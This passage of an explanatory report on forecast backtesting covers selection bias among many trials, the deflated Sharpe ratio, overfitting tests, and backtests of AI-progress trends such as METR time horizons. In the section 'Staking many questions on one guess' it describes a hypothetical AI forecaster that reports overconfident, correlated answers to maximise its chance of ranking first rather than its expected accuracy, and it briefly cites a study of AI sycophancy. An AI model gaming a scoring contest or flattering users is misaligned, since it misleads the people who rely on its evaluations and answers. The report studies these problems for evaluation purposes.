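For larger tests, Miller recommends reporting each score with its standard error, the number of questions and the number of groups. Testers should also not treat a wide interval as evidence of no effect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with an interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. It rightly calls this result inconclusive and estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models.

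These intervals account only for chance in which cases were sampled, and they assume that future cases will resemble past ones. The swapped El Niño periods show how badly that assumption can fail, so testers with enough data should also report results for separate periods. Ferro, Fricker and colleagues (*Evaluating decadal hindcasts*, 2013) warn that past performance can be a poor guide to future climate predictions, but argue that it still contains useful information. They propose using it to make explicit, quantitative judgements about future performance. With only six past cases, such a judgement will depend mostly on whether there are good reasons to expect the method to work.

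## How much does trying many methods inflate the best result?

A backtest with plenty of independent cases and no leakage can still overstate a method's performance if the researcher tried many methods and reports only the best. Every backtest score depends partly on luck, and the highest score usually reflects more good luck than the others. The method that earned it will probably score lower on new data.

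The four trend-based rules tested on the invented benchmark in earlier sections had mean errors between 3.3 and 8.0 points. A researcher who published only the 3.3 would present the best of four attempts as if it were the only one. Researchers can easily run larger searches without noticing. Someone who can choose among five benchmarks, four starting years and five kinds of curve has 100 possible backtests.

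### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Finance researchers have studied this problem closely, because a computer can test thousands of trading strategies on the same past prices. Analysts usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats government bonds by 6 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

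A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck will push its ratio in a backtest above or below that. Over y years of data, the standard deviation of this luck is about 1/√y, so it is 1 for a one-year backtest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the highest ratio to expect from N independent worthless strategies over one year:

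expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN)).

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) checked the formula by simulating 10,000 sets of 100 worthless strategies, and the best in each set averaged 2.5. The same formula works for any score whose random variation is roughly normal, and it gives the result in standard deviations.

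| Independent worthless strategies | Expected best Sharpe ratio over one year | Years of data needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 23.7 |

The last column is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than about 45 independent strategies should expect to find one with a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, even if none of them works.

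The inflation grows fastest over the first few strategies tried. Going from one strategy to ten raises the expected best result from 0 to 1.57, about as much as going from a thousand to a million. Researchers who tried only ten strategies therefore still need to account for it.

The formula assumes independent trials, but most searches try many versions of the same idea. In a second paper, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) simulated about four years of random daily prices and searched for a monthly trading rule. They varied the day on which the rule opened a position, how long it held the position, how large a loss it tolerated and whether it bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Over four years, the formula predicts a best score of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules and about 1.27 for 100.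 The lower score makes sense because many of the rules differed by only a day or two. One simulation is too little to estimate the equivalent number of independent rules precisely, but it shows that counting every version can greatly overstate the size of a search.

Undercounting trials is probably more common. Bailey and colleagues say that published backtests almost never state how many trials the researchers ran. Even careful researchers may forget ideas they dropped after glancing at a chart, and they cannot count what other people tried on the same data.

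### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this kind of selection and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The analyst first works out how high the best Sharpe ratio would be if every strategy were worthless. This threshold, SR₀, is the expected best from the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The analyst then measures how far the winner is above the threshold:

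deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)].

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns in the backtest, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Both Sharpe ratios are per period, so with daily returns the analyst divides annual ratios by √252, where 252 is the number of trading days in a year. The skewness s is negative for a strategy that usually makes small gains but sometimes loses heavily, and the kurtosis k is high when extreme returns are common. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

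*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* gives an example in which the best of 100 trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The Sharpe ratios of the 100 trials have a variance of 0.5. The table shows how the result would change if the same trial had been the best of fewer or more trials with the same variance.

| Strategies tried | Threshold (annual Sharpe ratio) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
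|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | more than 0.9999 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |

A result that looks almost certain from a single trial is unremarkable as the best of 1,000. Even as the best of 100, it falls below the customary 0.95 threshold.

The 0.90 means that if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were equal to the threshold, 90 per cent of backtests would give a ratio below 2.5. The blog post misreads it as a 90 per cent chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive. The chance that the strategy works also depends on the base rate, which is the share of strategies of this kind that work. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this misreading of p-values among five common errors, along with failing to correct for multiple trials.

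The deflated Sharpe ratio also depends on the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. If daily returns are independent, luck alone would give worthless strategies a variance of about 0.2 over 1,250 days. A variance of 0.5 suggests that some of the 100 strategies really were better than others, but the formula treats all of the variation as luck. Using 0.2 instead lowers the threshold to about 1.13 and raises the deflated ratio from 0.90 to 0.993. An analyst who reports a deflated Sharpe ratio should therefore also publish the variance and the number of trials, because a different but reasonable choice could reverse the conclusion.

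### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second approach, which requires no formula for luck, is to split the record in half, find the method that did best in one half, and check how it ranked in the other. The evaluator repeats this for every possible split. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the best method in one half ranks below the median of all the methods in the other half.

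Suppose a researcher has tried four strategies over four years and judges them by their total return (invented numbers, in percentage points).

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 7 | −5 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four years.

| Years used to pick the winner | Winner | Its rank in the other two years |
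|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 3rd |
| 1 and 3 | A | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 2nd |
| 2 and 3 | C | 4th |
| 2 and 4 | B | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | D | 3rd |

The winner ends up in the bottom half in four of the six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 67 per cent. Strategy A has by far the highest total, but most of that comes from a single year, and the strategy never wins without that year.

For real data, Bailey and colleagues suggest cutting the record into 16 blocks and keeping the days within each block in order. There are 12,870 ways to split these blocks into two equal halves. If the backtest carries no information about later performance, the strategy that does best in one half should fall below the median in the other about half the time, so a probability near 50 per cent is already a bad result. They suggest rejecting a strategy when this probability is above 5 per cent.

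The researchers tried 8,800 trading rules on random prices. The best rule's Sharpe ratio of 1.27 was highly significant by a test that ignored how many rules had been tried, but the probability of overfitting was 55 per cent. In about 53 per cent of splits, the rule that did best in one half of the data lost money in the other. The researchers then simulated new prices with a real pattern, by raising the average return on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting was only 13 per cent. Each result comes from a single simulation, though the contrast is large.

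In another of their simulations the probability was close to 100 per cent, because they had adjusted every strategy so that its Sharpe ratio over the whole record was exactly zero. A strategy that did well in one half of the record therefore had to do badly in the other. Real worthless strategies don't have this constraint, so they don't normally score that badly.

The measure assesses how the winner was selected and provides little evidence of whether it is any good. The probability will be high if all the strategies are excellent and about equally so, because the winner in one half of the data will often fall below the median in the other. It will be low if every strategy loses money but one reliably loses the least. Researchers can also distort it by leaving out failed trials or by adding hopeless ones that make the winner look consistent. Bailey and colleagues warn against using it to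 choose a strategy, since researchers would then risk overfitting to it too.

The thousands of splits don't add any data. If the whole record comes from a rising market, every half of it does too. Many of the splits also use later years to pick the winner and earlier years to test it, which no forecaster could do. That is acceptable for checking whether rankings are stable, but it can't replace a backtest that moves forward in time.

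### White's reality check

The reality check, an older test that the economist Halbert White proposed in 2000, addresses a simpler question than the probability of overfitting does. It tests whether the best method really beats a reference forecast or only appears to because so many methods were tried.

The tester starts with a table of each method's advantage over the reference in each period, and notes the highest average advantage. The tester then subtracts each method's average from its row, so that every method's average advantage is zero. Next, the tester builds an artificial record by drawing periods at random from this adjusted table, with replacement, and notes the highest average in it. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial records whose highest average is at least as high as the real one.

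Each draw uses the same periods for every method, so two nearly identical methods stay nearly identical in every artificial record, and including both hardly raises the maximum. The tester therefore doesn't need to estimate the number of independent trials, which is the weak point of the deflated Sharpe ratio. When errors in neighbouring periods are correlated, the tester draws blocks of consecutive periods instead of single ones.

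White's reality check needs only a record of scores, so it seems to apply beyond strategies that rest on a regression, which is where Bailey and colleagues think tests of this family are mainly useful. The record must include every method the researcher tried, and many poor but erratic methods can make the test too strict, because they raise the maximum in the artificial records without having any chance of achieving the best real score. If the methods are all excellent and similar, the reality check would correctly find that the best one beats the reference, but the probability of overfitting would be high. A reader needs the reality check to decide whether to use any of the methods, and the probability of overfitting to judge whether the winner deserves to rank first.

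A more familiar safeguard is to set aside part of the record and test only the chosen method on it. If nobody has looked at that data and one method gets one test, its score there isn't inflated, however many methods the researcher tried first. Bailey and colleagues object that this safeguard ignores the number of methods tried, and they are right if the researcher looks at the data more than once or already knows what happened in those years. The safeguard also needs a lot of data. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using it with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.

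### Choosing predictors with the whole record

Researchers in many fields search for predictors rather than complete methods. Someone who tests one variable and gets a t-ratio of 2 (an effect twice its standard error) has a p-value of about 0.05. *Backtesting*, an article on trading strategies, points out that the same standard cannot apply to someone who tries 100 variables, because some will reach 2 by chance. About five should reach either 2 or −2.

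Seasonal climate forecasts are especially prone to this inflation because the records are short and there are many candidate predictors, such as the sea temperature at each of hundreds of places. With 40 years of data and 100 independent predictors that are all useless, the strongest correlation with the outcome will typically be a little over 0.4. If the researcher had tested only that predictor, the p-value would have been about 0.01.

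Researchers often try to guard against this by leaving out one year at a time, refitting the formula to the other years and predicting the missing one. In 2009 Timothy DelSole and Jagadish Shukla showed that this fails if the researchers have already used the full record to choose the predictors, because the omitted year influenced that choice and is no longer independent. This is a form of leakage, like the bias corrections in the El Niño hindcasts. To avoid it, researchers have to repeat the whole search for each omitted year, using only the remaining years. They may find that a different predictor performs best almost every time, which is also informative.

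Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of this sort. The service, which Google launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate flu levels well before official figures came out. Google's engineers screened millions of search terms against a few years of official data and kept the terms that matched best. Flu peaks in winter, as do many searches unrelated to illness, so a term could match closely without being useful. Weekly figures with such a strong seasonal pattern also contain far fewer independent cases than weeks.

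Google Flu Trends went on to overestimate flu persistently. The selection of search terms was probably only part of the reason. Even well-chosen terms would have become less accurate, because Google kept changing its search engine, which affected what people typed, and alarming news about flu led healthy people to search for symptoms.

### Why winners do worse later

A strategy chosen for its high backtest score can be expected to score lower later, even if it is good. Suppose 100 strategies have true Sharpe ratios that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so some really do make money. Over five years, luck adds a variance of 0.2 to the 0.25 from real differences, so the backtested ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.67. The best of them should score about 1.70. Real differences account for only 0.25/0.45, or 56 per cent, of the variance, so the best estimate of the winner's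 true ratio is 56 per cent of its score, or about 0.94.

An investor who picked that strategy would see its Sharpe ratio fall by 44 per cent, even though the strategy itself had not changed. It would still be a much better choice than the average strategy, but the investor might conclude that it had stopped working. The fall would be larger if the backtest were shorter or the strategies differed less in quality.

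Traders can cause a similar fall by copying a strategy that works, because buying the same shares pushes up the price. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff found a way to separate this effect from selection for published predictors of stock returns. They compared each predictor's returns in the years the original study covered, between the end of its data and its publication, and after publication. Few traders would have known about the finding in the middle period, so a fall then is mostly due to selection. A further fall after publication is more likely to come from trading.

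Returns fell in the period between the end of the original sample and publication, and they also fell after publication. The first fall is best read as an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some traders may have discovered the pattern for themselves. The second may also have other causes, such as cheaper trading in later years, though it is hard to see why those would follow each paper's publication date so closely.

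Thomas Wiecki and colleagues compared the backtests of several hundred algorithms, written by users of one trading platform, with the algorithms' later performance. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted the later one, and the gap between them tended to be larger when the user had run more backtests. Selecting the best of many backtests would produce that pattern, while copying by other traders would not. This evidence is not conclusive, because people with weak ideas may run more backtests before they find something that looks good.

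### Staking many questions on one guess

The winner of a forecasting contest is also the best of many trials, and a forecaster can exploit this. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, in September 2024, forecasts political and economic events for the following year. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election that November. Honest forecasts would weigh both possibilities in every answer, but the system is more likely to come first if it treats one candidate's victory as certain.

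Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election. Each of 100 forecasting questions has an 80 per cent chance of resolving yes if the first candidate wins and a 20 per cent chance if the second wins. A forecaster who reports the true odds says 50 per cent on every question, while one who gambles on the first candidate winning says 80 per cent.

| | First candidate wins | Second candidate wins | Expected Brier score |
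|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler | about 0.16 | about 0.52 | 0.34 |

The system that gambles is the worse forecaster, but it has an even chance of beating every honest competitor by a wide margin. If two systems gamble on opposite results, one of them will almost certainly rank first. Under a proper score such as this one, reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score but not the best chance of coming first. For comparing the systems, the 100 questions are close to a single case.

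Human forecasters do this deliberately. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning and took into account how many competitors had made similar predictions. An AI system could get the same advantage unintentionally by being overconfident in a consistent direction. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems do, partly because their answers are often inconsistent with one another. But when many systems with different biases compete, the top score is still likely to overstate the winner's skill.

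Their remedy is to test over several separate periods, each with its own forecast origin. Changing only the dates of the events is not enough, because someone forecasting from September 2024 faces the same uncertain election whether the questions are about 2025 or 2026. In the example above, a gambler who made a similar bet in each of three periods would beat the honest forecaster's average score only by being right all three times, a chance of one in eight. But among 100 such gamblers, about a dozen would manage it, so a leaderboard with more entrants needs more periods.

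## How have methods for extrapolating AI progress done on past models?

People often predict AI progress by drawing a curve through the results of past models and extending it. Few researchers have backtested such curves, and their tests mostly cover forecasts of a year or less.

An early example is David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), which related language models' scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, to the computing power used to train them. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict average performance across the tasks but not performance on individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. However, someone worried about one dangerous ability needs to predict performance on individual tasks.

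### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the scores of the best models. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power that went into its training. Two of the six go directly from there to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(a × input + b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent, and a and b are the values that best fit past models.

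The other four first use a straight line to predict a model's general capability, then convert that into a score with an S-shaped curve. They measure capability with either an Elo rating or the first principal component (PC-1). The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

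The team tested all six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then ran a rolling-origin evaluation with three origins, each time fitting the routes to the earlier groups and predicting the next one. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points.

| Capability measure in between | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
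|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 did best. When the team used PC-1 to predict a benchmark, they calculated PC-1 without that benchmark and used only data available up to that point, which prevents an obvious leak. Leakage is harder to prevent with Elo ratings, because a model's rating can change as people compare it with newer models. A strict backtest would use the ratings from each forecast origin.

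The paper does not compare the routes with a simple reference such as no change. The direct route from release date continues a trend, so it can serve as one reference. Relative to it, the route through PC-1 has a skill of 1 − 8.2/12.5, or 0.34, and the route through Elo has 0.24.

A forecast of no change might have been harder to beat, because some of the test periods lasted only two months. If the best score on a benchmark rises steadily by 30 points a year, it rises by only 5 points in two months, so a forecast of no change would be at most 5 points too low. An error of 8.2 points would then mean negative skill.

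The team's choice of which models to score may also have made the routes look more accurate than they were. They counted errors only for models on the frontier, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for the compute routes, no model with less computing power) had outscored. If a route predicted a large rise and no new model beat the earlier ones, none of the new models would be on the frontier and the failed prediction would go unscored. A better target would be the best score so far at the end of each period, which exists even when no new model sets a record. The two columns of the table also probably cover different models, because a model can be on the frontier for its date but not for its computing power.

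With so few frontier models, the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points could easily be chance. Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo-based method for their real forecasts, even though it came second, because Elo ratings are public for almost all leading models. Since they did not choose the top-ranked method, there is less reason to worry that they picked whichever of the six did best by luck.

### The forecasts for early 2026

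The team used this method to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that people have checked. They forecast that by January 2026 models would score 54 per cent in the team's own simple program and 87 per cent with the best publicly known programs and prompts. (The paper's introduction gives 55 and 85 per cent.) The gap was already large when they wrote, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving about 33 per cent of the problems in their simple program and 62 per cent in the best public one.

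In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest published by the end of that year. The higher forecast was about 6 points too high, which is a respectable result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. A forecast of no change from the earlier 62 per cent would have been 19 points too low. Part of the error may come from assuming that a perfect model would score 100 per cent, because the highest possible score is lower if some of the problems are faulty.

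The lower forecast is harder to judge because developers don't use the team's simple program to produce their published scores. The team had called this forecast conservative, partly because it didn't account for models that use more computing power on each answer. With two forecasts 33 points apart, someone could also pick the more successful one later, so anyone scoring them should decide beforehand which published results to compare with each forecast.

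This is one outcome on one benchmark, and the backtest provides little evidence about whether to expect similar accuracy elsewhere. It covered general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, while the forecasts were about agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer lead times. Some of their intervals were suitably wide. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the 95 per cent interval for when models would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

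### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

so a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and each model has one capability. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. On this scale the capability of the best models has grown by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

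To test whether this trend could predict later models, they cut off the data in autumn 2024 (the paper mentions both September and October) and extended the straight line for a year. The extended line was slightly too low. They attribute this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

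Ho and colleagues chose a cutoff just before reasoning models arrived, which they call in some sense the most pessimistic choice. That is better than choosing one that favors the method, and a method that misses only slightly at an unfavorable cutoff may do well at others. But they tested only one cutoff, and they chose it because they knew what came next.

Their other results suggest that the miss could have been larger with a slightly different fit. When they allowed the growth rate to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. Extending the earlier rate would have given a forecast about 0.34 units too low after a year, or about 60 per cent of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A line fitted up to September includes a few months of the faster growth, so it should miss by less. The April date also casts doubt on reasoning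 models as the explanation, because the first ones came several months later. Either something else had already sped up progress, or the method cannot date the change precisely.

A strict backtest would also re-estimate every model's capability using only the benchmark results that existed at the cutoff. Seventeen of the benchmarks in the collection came out after September 2024. If their results help set the scale, they can also shift the estimates for older models, and the starting data would then include information from after the cutoff.

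Ho and colleagues built a detector to identify changes in the growth rate soon after they happen, and tested it on simulated data. Under realistic conditions it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations without an acceleration. If it detects 90 per cent of real accelerations and one period in ten contains one, only about 21 per cent of its alarms would be correct, by the formula for rare events given earlier. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

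### A worked example with METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take skilled people between one second and about 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted the curve

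probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 171 to 249 days.

The leading model in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its horizon was about 50 minutes according to the abstract and 59 minutes according to a later section. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend predicts a horizon of

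50 × 2^(273/212) ≈ 122 minutes,

or about two hours. Starting from 59 minutes gives 144. METR measured 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, on the original tasks.

Because the quantity grows multiplicatively, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. The forecast of 122 minutes was 1.24 doublings too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 2.53 too low. The trend therefore has a skill of about 0.51 relative to no change. A forecast of no change is easy to beat when a quantity grows this fast, so a more elaborate method would need to beat the constant-growth trend instead.

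One model is a weak test, so the table shows the same forecast applied to each model that set a record on the original tasks after the paper came out. The 95 per cent intervals are METR's.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 59 | 94 | 48–165 |
| Grok 4 | July | 78 | 109 | 48–235 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 85 | 114 | 56–215 |
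| GPT-5 | August | 85 | 138 | 68–281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 120 | 173 | 81–411 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 122 | 289 | 110–1,268 |

All six forecasts were too low, but each lies within the interval for the measured value. The six results share a starting point and a set of tasks, so they are much closer to one case than to six. They suggest that horizons grew faster than the long-run trend, but the size of the error depends heavily on when the test ends. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the last model, the measured value is 1.4 times the forecast. With Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, it is 2.4 times the forecast.

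The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is so wide because the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed and timed six of these, and METR estimated the length of the others. In a note on the limits of its method, METR cautions that the true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. It adds that wrong estimates for the long tasks could distort how much progress seems to have accelerated in 2025.

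The result also depends on the success rate the forecaster chooses. At 80 per cent success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 15 minutes and the trend's doubling time was 213 days, which predicts about 36 minutes for November 2025. According to METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 32, so the trend was slightly too optimistic. The 80 per cent figures deserve less weight than the 50 per cent figures because METR reads both off the same two-parameter curve, and better results on long tasks can flatten that curve and lower the 80 per cent horizon. A tester should still state the success rate before looking at the outcomes.

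### Which growth rate, and from where?

A forecaster at the time could have used any of several doubling times in the March 2025 paper. The table shows the prediction each would have given for Claude Opus 4.5, starting from 50 minutes.

| Doubling time | Based on | Forecast (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | All models since 2019 | 122 |
| 191 days | Models since 2023, without the shortest tasks | 135 |
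| 104 days | Models from 2024 | 308 |
| 70 days | Results on SWE-bench Verified | 746 |

The forecast from the 104-day rate comes within 7 per cent of the measured 289 minutes. None of the four forecasts uses later data, but a researcher who now reported only this one would be selecting the most accurate after seeing the result. Kwa and colleagues discussed the faster trend and its implications, but had much less confidence in it because it was based on only six models.

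They also had a sensible reason to prefer the slower rate. Their early work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, so they wrote a set of very short tasks that could also measure older models. The task writers did not look at how AI models performed on the tasks. The trend since 2023, extended backwards, roughly matched the older models' results. This was a real test of the long-run trend, but a growth rate that fits the previous four years can still be wrong for the next nine months.

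METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. This backtest cannot use that figure because the underlying data include Claude Opus 4.5, the model whose horizon the forecaster is trying to predict. The figure also comes from a revised set of tasks; on the original tasks, it was 109 days. The 89-day figure predicts 419 minutes, which would not improve the score, but leaked information invalidates a backtest whether or not it helps.

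The doubling time since 2019 fell only slightly over the same period, from 212 days in the first paper to 196 days in January 2026. A line fitted to six or seven years of data reacts slowly to one fast year, so the long-run rate can look stable while forecasts based on it fall well short. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the same rate gives somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, mentions that figure and says that forecasts made only a month earlier "already feel much too conservative".

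The forecast also depends on the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the fitted line when it came out. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, was late 2029, which implies that the line was at roughly 35 minutes in February 2025. Starting there gives a forecast of about 85 minutes for November, compared with 122 minutes when starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own horizon.

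A forecaster who starts from the latest record-holding model assumes that its lead over the trend line will last, while one who starts from the line assumes that the lead was luck or a temporary spurt. Luck probably explains some of the lead, because the record-holder is the best of several models whose measured horizons all contain noise. A starting point between the two would have been reasonable in March 2025, but later models moved further above the line, so even the higher starting point was too low.

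Over a long lead time, an error in the starting point affects a forecast less than an error in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the starting horizon delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Over nine months the two errors can matter about equally, so a method may do well in a short backtest because of its starting point, and the result may reveal little about its growth rate.

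### Curves that agree about the past

All of these forecasts assume exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online in 2026, fitted four growth curves to the data from METR's revised tasks. One was exponential, two (the quadratic and the power-law) allowed the doubling time to shrink, and the fourth, a saturating curve, levelled off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different dates for future horizons.

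| Growth curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

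The intervals are too narrow, as the post acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. Each interval also assumes that its curve is correct, so someone unsure which curve to use should have a wider interval than any single row gives.

In the comments on the post, one of the people behind METR's measurements objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the older models badly. The reanalysis then added those models, and the four curves still fit about equally well. All four fit poorly around a visible bend in the record, which a single smooth curve cannot follow.

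Kwa and colleagues considered other curves but kept the exponential because it fitted well with only two parameters. They thought a more flexible curve would probably fit the noise in data from 11 leading models. That is a good reason to use the exponential as the reference forecast, but it doesn't make the exponential more likely to hold over many years. As they point out, the early part of a curve that eventually levels off looks almost the same as an exponential.

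A backtest could in principle choose between the curves by fitting each to the models available at successive dates and scoring its predictions of later models. But curves that nearly coincide over the recorded period also make similar predictions a few months ahead. METR says its error bars have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, which would hide such small differences. The curves differ clearly only several years ahead, and the measured record is too short to provide many independent tests that far ahead.

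The choice can therefore dominate a long-range forecast. METR's note gives the example of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing only the model's setting for how quickly the doubling time shrinks can move the predicted date of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

METR still stands by the long-run rate, with horizons doubling every six to seven months, and by the extrapolation that they will reach one month around 2030. It considers both more important than any one model's horizon. The evidence supports the doubling rate for 2019 to 2025, but the outcome of the extrapolation isn't known yet, and horizons grew faster than predicted in its first nine months. The one-month horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, METR measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

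Scoring the competing curves will also require harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of days or weeks, and its score would give almost no indication of which.

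## How have dated forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened?

Some people publish dated forecasts of AI progress and later compare them with events. These are prospective tests, but hindsight can still affect the grading because someone, often the forecaster, has to decide afterwards what counts as a success.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions as hits, partials or misses, and warns readers to be suspicious of the partials. For 2025 it recorded two hits, five partials and three misses. Its success rate is 20 per cent if partials count as misses and 45 per cent if each counts as half a hit. Both figures also depend on how easy the predictions were.

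### A survey about 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest began asking people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the survey's median forecast does not represent AI experts in general.

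| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
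| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too low by almost half |
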